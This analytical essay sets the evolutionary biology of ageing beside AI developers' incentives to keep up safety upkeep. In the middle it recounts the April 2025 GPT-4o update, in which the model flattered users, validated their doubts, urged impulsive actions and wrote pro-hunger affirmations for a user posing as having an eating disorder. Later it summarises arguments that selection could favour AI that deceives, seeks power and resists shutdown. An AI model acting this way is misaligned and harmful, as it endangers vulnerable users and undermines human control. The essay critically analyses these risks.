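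The small effects add up. Among the third of participants with the strongest genetic tendency towards an early first birth, 80.0% were expected to live to 76, compared with 83.9% of the third with the weakest tendency. The pattern held among people with the same number of children, so the strain of having more children cannot fully explain it.

Long and Zhang also checked whether selection was favouring the harmful variants. Among people born between 1940 and 1969, the version that favoured reproduction became more common over time for 12 of the 98 variants and less common for two. Only six of these 14 changes, all of them increases, passed a stricter test for chance.

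Some of the link may be social rather than physiological. Long and Zhang note that a mutation that reduced a person's education might lead to both more children and a shorter life. Biobank volunteers are also healthier than average, and the study could not follow survival past 76.

Austad and Hoffman (2019), in *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans*, had explained that they left human studies out of their review because correlations cannot establish cause as experiments can. Austad nevertheless called the Biobank result the "first strong evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy in humans", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Direct link established between fertility related genes and lifespan*.

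Mc Auley also cites a study of 795 women of the Tsimane, a people who live by foraging and small-scale farming. Women with two copies of *APOE-ε4*, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and heart disease, had more children than the others.

### When late harm is a by-product

Gems and Kern (2024), in *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy*, argue that so many genes help early and harm late because the parts of a body are so interconnected that improving one often makes another worse. For example, a cell that produces energy faster gets less energy from each unit of fuel. They call diseases of old age "bad spandrels". A spandrel is the space that builders unavoidably create when they set arches side by side, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould had used the word for by-products of evolution.

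Constraint can also cause decline with no early benefit, because some useful traits may be impossible to evolve and a body might fail without them. Late harm alone is therefore weak evidence for Williams's theory. Researchers also have to find the early benefit, which is why the worm contests are valuable.

Gems and Kern doubt that the disposable soma theory explains most ageing. Accumulated damage is a major cause of cancer, but its role in heart disease and type 2 diabetes is much less clear. Some conditions arise because a useful process continues too long. Aggour and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Integrating evolutionary theory into a framework for the mechanistic evaluation*, give the example of heart muscle that thickens under high pressure. The thickening helps at first, but if the growth signals persist, the muscle scars and the heart can fail. They suggest suppressing growth signals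 when growth is overactive and boosting repair when maintenance is insufficient.

AI developers may face a similar choice of remedies. More money for monitoring and patching should help when the problem is neglected upkeep. If a product's design keeps causing harm, the developer may have to change the design and give up some of what made it attractive.

### Design choices in AI

A developer might let an AI agent make purchases without asking for confirmation. Customers notice the convenience on the first day, while expensive mistakes turn up over the following year. Or a developer might have a chatbot remember everything its users tell it. Its answers improve quickly, but the store of private information grows, and so does the damage a leak would do. Both choices increase the upkeep the product needs, even though neither cuts the upkeep budget.

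The weight of a late harm depends on whether it is counted against the model or the company. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, about 15 months later. A harm that took two years to appear would come after most of the older model's useful life, so *p* for the model would be small, but the company would still face the consequences. Managers who judge each model by its own results will therefore tend to give late harm less weight than the company's owners should.

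### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI uses reward signals to score a model's responses during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

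Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

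The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, testers had misgivings and the company released the update anyway because the numbers looked good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

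None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

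OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

The update resembles antagonistic pleiotropy because the same training choices raised the early measures of success and caused the later harm. An A/B test can count ratings and return visits within days, while emotional dependence may take weeks or months to develop. Return visits are also an ambiguous measure. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

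But the drawbacks of HH appeared too soon to fit Williams's theory well. Many users disliked the update immediately, and OpenAI reversed it within days, whereas an animal cannot reverse a gene. The selection also took place among versions of one product inside one company, so the episode is not evidence that careless developers displace careful ones.

The version that replaced HH is a closer match to antagonistic pleiotropy. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

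The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, and some families have since sued. The count does not show which version each person used or how many would have become ill anyway. OpenAI could not see the scale of the problem at the time because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

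GPT-5, which was released in August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was colder. This suggests it was hard to separate the warmth that attracted people from the agreeableness that harmed some of them, at least with the methods OpenAI had then.

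By mid-October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers gained a choice of personalities. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by year's end.

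## What experiments on evolving lifespans found

If selection sets how well animals maintain themselves, biologists should be able to change a species' lifespan by changing which animals breed. They have tried this mostly with fruit flies and small worms, whose generations take days or weeks. They usually split one population into several, breed each by a different rule, and then raise the descendants in identical conditions to see how long they live.

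### Breeding only from old flies

An experimenter can select for late reproduction by discarding every egg that flies lay in their first few weeks. A fly that dies before collection starts leaves no descendants, however many eggs it laid. Hamilton's value of survival therefore stays at its maximum until then, whereas in an ordinary population it starts falling when flies first lay eggs. The rule is similar to withholding an employee's pay until the long-term results are known.

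Early attempts gave inconsistent results. Michael Rose's *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster* (1984) reported a replicated experiment on the common laboratory fruit fly, in which the late-breeding lines consistently aged later. Leo Luckinbill's group published a similar result the same year. Rose and Brian Charlesworth had already run a three-generation trial, and Linda Partridge and Kevin Fowler later repeated the selection on two strains from different parts of the world. The table draws mainly on a review by Bylino, Ogienko and colleagues (2024), *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability*.

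| Experiment | Mother's age when she laid the eggs kept | Generations | Lifespan | Early egg-laying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Charlesworth | 19–20 days | 3 | Longer | Lower |
| Rose | 28 days, rising to 70 | 15 | Longer, especially in females | Reviewers disagree |
| Luckinbill's group | 28 days, rising to 58 | 16 | Almost doubled | Lower |
| Partridge and Fowler | About 30 days, rising to about 70 | 8 to 57, depending on the line | Longer | No difference |

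Descendants of Luckinbill's flies were still breeding late more than 35 years later. Fabian, Garschall and colleagues report in *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila* (2018) that after at least 144 generations, these flies lay fewer eggs when young and live 40–50% longer than control flies, well short of double. The smaller increase may partly be due to the choice of controls, which bred at random ages, while the original experiment also had lines that bred only when young. In another fruit fly species, breeding only from the young had itself shortened life.

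Arking (1987) selected flies for 25 generations, until their average lifespan exceeded the longest lifespan in the control line. The selected flies gained the extra time before they began to decline. Bylino and colleagues report that both long-lived and control flies died about 10 to 12 days after their last fertile day.

It is less clear whether Rose's flies reproduced less early in life as they evolved to live longer. Bylino and colleagues report that early egg-laying did not fall, which they take as evidence against a necessary trade-off. Fabian and colleagues list the same experiment among those that found a trade-off. Later work on Rose's lines suggests there was one. The long-lived females had ovaries half the size of the controls', and both sexes carried more fat and survived starvation better. When experimenters bred these lines from young flies again, early egg-laying rose and resistance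 to starvation fell back to the controls' level, which suggests that the flies had been storing food they could have used to make eggs.

But the same flies kept their resistance to drying out and to alcohol vapour after 22 generations of early breeding. Either this resistance reduced their fitness very little, or the lines had lost the gene variants they needed to revert.

Partridge and Fowler's long-lived flies laid as many eggs early in adult life as the others, but took longer to develop from egg to adult. That delay is a serious disadvantage in a growing population, and an experimenter who counted only eggs would miss it.

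Delaying reproduction did not always lengthen lifespan. One group selected a highly inbred strain, whose members were genetically almost alike, for eight generations and got no response. Responses were strong when many larvae shared the food, and weak or absent when few did. Bylino and colleagues suggest that crowding kills the weaker larvae and exposes differences that would stay hidden in easier conditions.

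### Killing adults instead

Comparisons between species seem to support Williams's prediction about danger. Mc Auley cites studies that link long life to flight, living in trees and protective shells, all of which protect animals from predators. But these animals also differ from others in many other ways. In *The worm that lived*, Chen and Maklakov (2013) think selection for using oxygen efficiently in flight is at least as likely as low predation to explain why birds and bats live long. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the level of danger.

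Stephen Stearns and his co-workers published such an experiment in 2000. For many generations they killed adult flies at random, at a high rate in some populations and a low rate in others. The populations that faced more killing evolved higher death rates even apart from this killing, as Williams had predicted. Fabian and colleagues also count this experiment among those in which longer life went with fewer eggs early in life.

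Laboratory populations usually stay the same size because the experimenter limits how many young go into the next generation. This is equivalent to crowding that limits births, and the models in the section on disposable soma predict that background hazard should affect how lifespan evolves under that condition. The fly experiments therefore support Williams's prediction in the case where theory backs it best, but they don't show what happens in a population that is expanding freely.

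David Reznick and his co-workers studied the effects of natural selection on guppies from the rivers of Trinidad. Guppies downstream live with a predatory fish that cannot reach those upstream. Reznick's group raised guppies from both kinds of population in the laboratory, without predators. According to *Genetic and Pharmacological Factors That Influence Reproductive Aging in Nematodes*, which summarises the 2004 study, the downstream guppies lived longer, began to breed earlier, produced young faster and stayed fertile to a later age.

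This is hard to reconcile with Williams's prediction, or with any simple trade-off, because the downstream fish did better on all these measures. One explanation is that predators catch the slowest fish, so staying in good condition helps survival most where predators are common. Chen and Maklakov note that the downstream guppies were better at evading predators, at least early in life. Another explanation is that predators reduce the population. If crowding had been killing adults, having fewer competitors would make a durable body more valuable, as in the crowding models.

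But a preference for weak prey does not guarantee this outcome. Lenart, Bienertová-Vašků and Berec (2021), in *Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects*, simulated 1,000 prey animals that inherited their rate of ageing, with predators that caught frail prey more easily. When slower ageing reduced the prey's fertility, more predation led to faster ageing. This effect was strong if the predators also took vigorous animals and slight if they took only the feeblest. When slower ageing did not reduce fertility, the effect of predation looked random, and it slowly faded when the predators' diet could also evolve. If these conditions vary from stream to stream, we would expect mixed results from the wild.

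### Random deaths and heat deaths in worms

The guppy results could not show which of these explanations was right, because predators change several things at once. In an experiment published in 2012, Hwei-yen Chen and Alexei Maklakov of Uppsala University separated the effect of how many animals die from the effect of which ones die. They used *Caenorhabditis remanei*, a relative of *C. elegans* that has separate males and females.

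The researchers set up 16 populations of worms, four for each combination of two death rates and two causes of death. In half of the populations, they killed worms by heat shock, a short spell of dangerous heat, using mild heat for the low death rate and severe heat for the high one. In the other half, they removed the same proportion of worms haphazardly. The heat killed worms that were bad at withstanding it, while the haphazard removal took worms regardless of their heat resistance. Comparing the two halves therefore shows what difference it makes which worms die when the number of deaths is the same.

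After 12 generations of selection, Chen and Maklakov let the worms breed for a couple of weeks without any killing, so that the direct effects of heat on parents and their young would fade. They then measured lifespans.

A higher death rate produced shorter-lived worms when deaths were random, as Williams would have expected, but longer-lived worms when heat killed them. Fewer worms survived to old age in both cases, so the rarity of old worms cannot explain why lifespan changed in opposite directions. In the toy model's terms, random killing raised the background hazard, *μ*, while heat raised *c*, the deadliness of poor upkeep.

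The proportion of worms that survived the heat rose between the second and seventh generations, and it rose most where the heat was severe. Adapting this quickly suggests that the starting population already had the necessary gene variants, since new mutations would have had little time to appear and spread.

Chen and Maklakov followed this with a study of males, *Condition dependence of male mortality drives the evolution of sex differences in longevity* (2014). Males of this species normally outlive females, but random deaths among males quickly eroded that advantage. As in the earlier study, the effect depended on the cause of death as well as the rate.

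Hazards that strike the weak do not necessarily lengthen life. Chen and Maklakov point to a mathematical model by Paul Williams and Troy Day in which the most common outcome is mixed, with slower decline early in life and faster decline later. The model allows several outcomes, including the one Chen and Maklakov found.

The heat also selected for heat resistance, and longer life evolved with it, probably because the proteins that protect a worm's cells from heat also protect them from other kinds of damage. Resistance to some other stresses has no such link with long life. Mites that eat worms swallow them whole, probably regardless of the worms' condition, so an outbreak of mites might act more like Chen and Maklakov's random removals. A hazard that kills weaker worms selects for the traits that help worms survive that hazard, and inspections might similarly improve only the safeguards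 that inspectors check.

The long-lived female worms from populations with severe heat had more young in total than females from populations with few random deaths, mainly because they had slightly more in mid-life. This was surprising, because they should have had fewer if repair takes resources from reproduction.

Chen and Maklakov considered several explanations. The heat might have removed mutations that harm both survival and fertility, but they thought such mutations were too rare to explain such a rapid change. Resisting stress might do little harm in a laboratory with plentiful food and hardly any disease. Because they applied no heat before the fourth day of adult life, they might have selected worms that increased their defences only in adulthood, after most of the growing was over. Or resisting stress might have impaired a trait they had not measured.

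Chen, Spagopoulou and Maklakov (2016) revived frozen worms from the same lines and found that males from the heat-shock populations reproduced less, both early in life and overall. Chen and Maklakov had at first thought that the males had kept their fertility too. *Slow development as an evolutionary cost of long life* describes two selection experiments on the same species that point to another drawback of long life, a longer time to reach maturity. As in Partridge and Fowler's flies, this drawback came before the worms began to breed.

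### Sterile animals and the cost of reproduction

Trade-offs like these are common. Thomas Flatt and Linda Partridge, in *Horizons in the evolution of aging* (2018), find them in selection experiments, laboratory mutants and natural gene variants. But a trade-off between long life and early reproduction need not come from competition for energy, which is the disposable soma theory's explanation. One way to test that explanation is to stop an animal from reproducing and see whether the energy it saves lengthens its life.

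The best-known test used the worm *C. elegans*. A newly hatched worm has two cells that will give rise to all its eggs and sperm. When researchers destroyed those two cells with a laser, the worm grew up sterile and lived much longer than usual, as the energy theory predicts. When they destroyed the whole gonad, including the tissue that surrounds the eggs and sperm, the worm was also sterile but lived no longer than a normal one, even though it should have saved at least as much energy.

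Pires da Silva, Kelleher and Reynoldson (2024), in *Decoding lifespan secrets*, attribute the difference to signals from the surrounding tissue, which seem to promote long life, and signals from the germ line, which normally counteract them. Worms that lack both tissues can still live longer if researchers give them dafachronic acid, a hormone that worms make from cholesterol. The details remain unsettled because other researchers using more sensitive methods did not confirm an early report that the hormone rises in worms without a germ line.

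The effect is also less general than it first appeared. Removing the germ line lengthens the lives of hermaphrodites in most worm species that have them, but it has little or no effect on the lifespan of true females in closely related species. Hermaphrodites produce so much yolk that reproduction may kill them unusually early, which would make them a poor guide to ageing in other animals.

Lind, Mautz and colleagues (2024), in *Sex‐specific growth and lifespan effects of germline removal in the dioecious nematode*, tried the same thing in *C. remanei*. They injected mothers with RNA that silenced a gene called *glp-1*, so that the offspring grew up without a germ line. This lengthened life in males that never mated, but not in unmated females or in either sex when the worms were kept with a partner. The sterile females also ended up smaller than fertile ones, which is unexpected if not reproducing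 left them with spare energy.

Lind and colleagues still do not rule out competition for resources. Both sexes survived heat better without a germ line, so their bodies were doing at least one kind of maintenance better. Males have far more germ cells to maintain than females, which might explain why only males lived longer. Lind and colleagues also cite an experiment on zebrafish in which males exposed to radiation repaired their germ line and did less to repair the rest of the body, whereas males without a germ line repaired the body more. This difference is hard to explain unless the two kinds of repair draw on something in common.

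Itamar Harel's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem ran a more gradual version of the test in the African turquoise killifish, which matures fast and dies young. They altered its genes to block reproduction at three points: after the eggs had formed yolk, before they did so, and before the fish had any germ cells. Earlier blocks save the fish more energy, so if only energy mattered, they should also lengthen its life more. Harel (2025), in *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging*, concludes instead that the presence of the germ line affects ageing beyond the energy it uses, and that it does so differently in each sex. Removing it lengthened the lives of males but not of females.

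In ongoing work, the same group altered a gene that helps set the timing of puberty. The fish grew and matured sooner but also showed signs of ageing sooner. That looks like antagonistic pleiotropy, with one gene setting the pace of both development and decline.

### Scarce energy or poor tuning

Diet experiments raise similar doubts. Animals on restricted diets often live longer and have fewer young, and the usual explanation is that they move scarce resources from breeding to repair. But Chen and Maklakov cite a study in which adding one amino acid, methionine, restored fertility without reducing the gain in lifespan. In another, the smell of food removed some of the benefit of a restricted diet. A smell provides no energy, so the animals must have been responding to information about food.

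Insulin signalling in worms is perhaps the clearest case. Weakening the gene *daf-2* throughout a worm's life reduces the number of offspring it has early on, but when Martin Lind, Maklakov and their co-workers silenced the gene only in adulthood, the worms lived longer without that loss. If the longer life had used up the resources needed for offspring, delaying the change should not have made a difference.

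In *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (2019), Maklakov and Tracey Chapman used such findings to propose that much ageing comes from processes that selection has optimised for early life and that continue later at levels that no longer suit the animal. A young animal needs rapid growth and protein production, but an older one would do better with less of both. Selection late in life is too weak to favour a mechanism that reduces them, so the animal can decline even when it has ample energy for repair. Maklakov and Chapman accepted that energy trade-offs exist but denied that they explain ageing in every case.

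Chen and Maklakov's argument resembles Mikhail Blagosklonny's hyperfunction theory, which attributes ageing to a growth programme that keeps running after growth has finished. A central part of that programme is TOR, a signalling pathway that speeds up protein production when food is plentiful. Heat-shock proteins slow protein production. Chen and Maklakov therefore suggest that their heat-resistant worms may have lived longer because their cells constantly made less protein, not because they put more resources into repair.

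Fabian and colleagues compared the genomes of four long-lived lines of Luckinbill's flies with those of two control lines, and immune genes stood out among the genes that had changed. The long-lived flies survived infections better, yet as they aged they tended to produce less of their antimicrobial proteins in response to infection. Ordinary adult flies lived longer when the researchers turned down a gene that activates this defence, and died much sooner when the researchers removed an inhibitor of it.

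The same could be true of a company's safeguards. A filter set up for last year's product may block harmless requests and miss new abuses, and spending more to run it would not help. Adjusting it might take little money or work. In the disposable soma theory, every improvement in upkeep takes resources from growth, but if poor tuning causes some of the neglect, developers could correct that part without giving up much.

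Comfortable laboratory conditions can hide the drawbacks of an apparent improvement, as Austad and Hoffman warn and the starvation contests between worms showed. If lowering insulin signalling in adulthood really does worms no harm, why have they not evolved to do it? Maklakov and Chapman answer that selection is weak by that age. A hidden drawback would also explain it. Chen and Maklakov's long-lived worms had seemed to have no drawbacks until researchers tested the males and timed the larvae.

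In the selection experiments, flies evolved longer lives when only eggs laid late in life produced the next generation, and worms did so when heat killed those least able to withstand it. These results hold whether the animals put more resources into repair or their bodies worked differently. It is still unclear how much growth or reproduction animals must give up for a given increase in lifespan, and the amount seems to vary with the species, the sex and the age at which the change takes effect.

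## Whether AI developers are under selection, and where they differ from organisms

In the experiments on flies and worms, researchers chose which animals would breed. No one selects AI companies this way, so it isn't obvious that they undergo selection at all.

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three requirements. Members of a population must vary, some variants must survive or multiply more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of this depends on genes, and scholars have applied the idea to languages, technologies and computer programs. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine?* that these requirements are a minimum and that a process can meet each of them to varying degrees.

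### Companies, models and working practices

AI developers differ from one another, and some grow much faster than others. The comparison with organisms is weakest on inheritance, because companies rarely give rise to new ones. Even when employees leave to start a rival, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021, they may well want to do things differently.

Habits can persist within a company, though. If a developer that neglects safety maintenance tends to keep neglecting it, and also gains market share, the industry's average level of maintenance falls. Boudry and Friederich treat cases like this, where members of a population grow without clearly reproducing, as marginal examples of natural selection.

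Suppose two developers of equal size spend 20% and 10% of their budgets on upkeep. If the careless one grows to 60% of the market, the industry average drops from 15% to 14%. If the careful developer also responds to losing market share by cutting its upkeep to 16%, the average drops to 12.4%. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be counted, the careful developer's cut accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.6 percentage points, and the shift in market share accounts for 0.8. Competition may have caused both changes, but only the shift in market share is selection among companies.

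Model versions meet all three requirements more fully. Developers make many candidates, keep those that score well, and reuse the code, data and training methods behind them in the next version. OpenAI chose the sycophantic GPT-4o update in roughly this way. Selection among versions can increase the maintenance a product needs without changing the maintenance budget.

Practices and staff inside a company also meet the requirements for selection. Teams compete for money and posts, successful managers spread their methods as they rise, and new employees learn from existing ones. A safety team that delays launches could shrink year after year even as the company thrives. One budget round is enough to have an effect, and no company has to fail. Outsiders seldom see these decisions, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

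| Level | Variation | Inheritance | Differential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | Weak: habits persist, but companies seldom have offspring | Yes, with a lot of luck |
| Model versions and features | Yes | Strong: developers reuse code, data and methods | Yes: developers keep what scores well |
| Practices and staff | Yes | Fairly strong, through hiring, training and written procedures | Yes, through budgets and promotions |

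### Blind selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection could become a dominant force in AI development. AI systems will vary, developers will copy and adapt the successful ones, and competition will push companies and governments to let AI make more of their decisions. A loosely constrained system has more options than a strictly constrained one, so it will often perform better. Hendrycks concluded that selection would favour systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, even if nobody wanted those traits.

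His conclusion is about how AI systems will behave, but part of his argument applies directly to safety maintenance. He thought that some developers would take shortcuts on safety to get ahead, however careful the others were. He argued that competition had already made AI less safe, citing the move from programs whose rules people could inspect to neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand.

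Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's requirements but think Hendrycks draws the wrong conclusion. They expect selfishness from blind selection, where no one chooses which traits to favour. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what those people want. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. People likewise decide which AI models to build, release and retire, and most customers want a model that does as it is told.

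They also argue that traits spread differently in AI development than in ordinary evolution. Companies borrow from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone directing it. They are more worried that AI is approaching the ecosystem scenario. The main example in Boudry's response, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of software agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people chose the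 coding tests that determine which agents produce successors.

Müller and his co-authors also object that control is divided among several parties. A developer may select for obedience, but platforms may then select for engagement, and markets for speed of release over safety. Boudry answers that these parties are still acting as breeders, even if there are many of them. If they produce something harmful, he says, the harm comes from human aims such as profit, as it does with cigarettes.

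That answer may show that AI systems won't evolve a will of their own, but it gives little reason to expect that developers will keep up safety maintenance. People who choose deliberately can still choose badly, as they did when they bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe.

Breeders also have to work with what they can observe. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, Müller and his co-authors argued in their reply that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry accepts this but notes that farmers managed for millennia without understanding genetics. Farmers could judge a crop by tasting it, and a customer choosing a chatbot can judge its answers within minutes, but the customer can hardly tell whether anyone is investigating last month's incidents.

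Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer. They add that this requires customers, regulators or courts to reward safety. Whether the AI industry meets this condition matters more for safety maintenance than whether AI's evolution counts as blind.

### How often companies die

If companies aged like animals, old ones would be more likely to die than young ones. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The mortality of companies*, using data on more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

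The companies' death rate was roughly constant at every age, much like the breakage rate of Medawar's test tubes, apart from a dip in the first few years. About half of the companies disappeared within ten years. A British study found a similar pattern. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 companies survived for 70 years after 1948, which implies a half-life of about 11 years.

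This doesn't rule out ageing in individual companies. If the weakest fail early, the survivors are sturdier on average, which could hide a gradual decline in each of them. Still, the data don't support the idea that companies generally neglect their own upkeep until they fail.

Few of these deaths were obvious failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1%, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. A half-life of ten years means that about 7% of companies disappear each year, but only about 0.6% of companies go bankrupt or are liquidated each year. The true failure rate is probably higher, since 43% of the deaths were classed as "other" or "unlisted".

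Death ends an animal's reproduction, but a company's owners may profit when the company disappears. If a buyer cannot see that a developer has neglected its upkeep, the owners can sell at a good price before the damage shows. The prospect of a sale therefore favours growth over upkeep, unless buyers inspect carefully.

### Whether better companies take over

Selection among companies also requires the more successful variants to grow relative to the others. Productivity should be a clear advantage. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) examined how much the more productive companies outgrew the rest among 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US in the early 2000s.

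They split each industry's productivity growth into two parts, as in the upkeep example above. One part came from companies becoming more productive, and the other from workers shifting towards companies that were already more productive. The second part was small in all four countries.

| Country | Share of productivity growth from shifts between companies (median industry) | Share of variation in sales growth linked to productivity (median industry) |
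|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| UK | 6% | 14% |
| US | 9% | 15% |

A negative figure means that workers moved, on balance, towards less productive companies. Dosi and colleagues could not measure the effect of companies entering or leaving the market, so they may have missed some selection. They found a modest link between productivity and sales growth, which came almost entirely from recent changes in productivity rather than from how productive a company was to begin with.

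In computers and electronics, perhaps the closest of these industries to AI, shifts between companies accounted for 51% of productivity growth in the UK, about 30% in France and the US, and −3% in Germany. So selection can be strong in a fast-moving industry, but it isn't always.

If efficient manufacturers gain ground so slowly, a developer that saves a few per cent of its budget by cutting safety maintenance may not gain much either. Neglect could still spread quickly through decisions inside companies, which is where most of the manufacturers' productivity growth came from.

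### Whether profit maximisers survive

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which companies that maximise profits are the ones that fail, although economists have often assumed that competition eliminates companies that don't. In the model, a company with uncertain earnings can keep money as a reserve or pay it out to its owners, and it fails if the reserve runs out.

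Each extra dollar in reserve is worth less to the company than the one before. Once its reserve is large enough, a company that wants to maximise the present value of its payouts will pay out any further earnings. Its reserve therefore never rises above a fixed ceiling, and a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. A company that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building its reserve, and has some chance of surviving forever.

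Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with a fixed reserve has a 1% chance of failing each year. It has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If a growing reserve instead halves that risk each year, the chance of ever failing is about 2%.

In Dutta and Radner's model, investors fund cautious companies as long as these can match the going rate of return. After a long time, practically all the surviving companies are ones that did not maximise profits.

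This closely resembles the disposable soma theory, in which the body that leaves the most offspring eventually fails. But an animal's offspring inherit its strategy, whereas shareholders can spend or invest a company's payouts however they like. A strategy of reproducing heavily and dying early can therefore spread among animals, while its corporate equivalent, high payouts and early failure, can still be rare among old companies.

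Other models give a different result. Blume and Easley (2002) found in *Optimality and natural selection in markets* that market selection does favour profit maximisers. Evidence from real companies does not settle the theoretical dispute, but it suggests that selection among companies is usually too weak to force every developer towards the same level of upkeep.

### Few developers and a lot of luck

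Selection is most reliable in large populations, where chance has less influence. In the Moran model, a standard model in population genetics, one member at a time dies at random and another's offspring takes its place. If one member has a 1% advantage in reproducing, the chance that its descendants will eventually take over rises from 0.01% to about 1% in a population of 10,000, but only from 10% to 10.5% in a population of ten.

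Since only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, a small saving on safety maintenance will seldom decide which of them prosper. A research breakthrough or a lost court case could easily matter more. Luck weakens selection for safety maintenance as much as selection against it, so the industry's standards could depend on the habits of whichever company happens to win.

A company with few rivals can also benefit from harming them. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when companies have market power, one that sacrifices some profit can outlast the profit maximisers if it hurts them more than itself. An AI developer might start a price war, which would leave all developers with less money for safety maintenance. Or it might support safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, which would increase maintenance.

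### Foresight and imitation

Unlike natural selection, managers can plan ahead. If they expect neglect to drive customers away in three years, they can spend more on upkeep now, without waiting for careless developers to fail. Foresight should therefore raise upkeep, but only to the level that best serves the company over the period its managers care about. It can also lower upkeep, if managers expect their rivals to make cuts and decide to cut first. Researchers study that problem in detail using models of AI races.

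Managers also need to know what will happen if they neglect maintenance. Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers understand AI systems less well than aircraft or reactors, and they consider this difference important for safety. A developer that cannot predict how a model will fail may spend too little on maintenance even if it intends to protect its long-term interests.

Companies can copy their rivals, too, whereas most animals inherit traits only from their parents. A profitable practice can spread across the industry in months, without any company failing. It can also spread before its drawbacks appear, like a gene that helps early in life and harms later. Rivals are more likely to copy what they can easily see, such as a popular new feature, than the monitoring behind it.

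Developers can also copy good safeguards from each other, but they do not always do so. For example, OpenAI's release process lacked a sycophancy test like Anthropic's. Imitation probably reduces safety maintenance as long as growth is easier to observe than safety, but it could increase maintenance if developers published more about their safeguards and incidents.

### Catching up later

A developer can hire more safety staff, rerun old tests and patch faults that it ignored for a year, whereas an animal that neglects repair when young often cannot undo the damage. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 showed that a company can quickly move resources towards safety when it wants to.

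This makes neglect less dangerous in the long run, but it also makes putting off upkeep more tempting in the short run. If a developer's money grows by 10% a year, putting off $100 of upkeep for three years pays as long as the work will then cost less than $133. If its money doubles every year, waiting pays as long as the work will cost less than $800. A fast-growing developer can therefore gain financially by waiting, even when the delay makes the work much more expensive.

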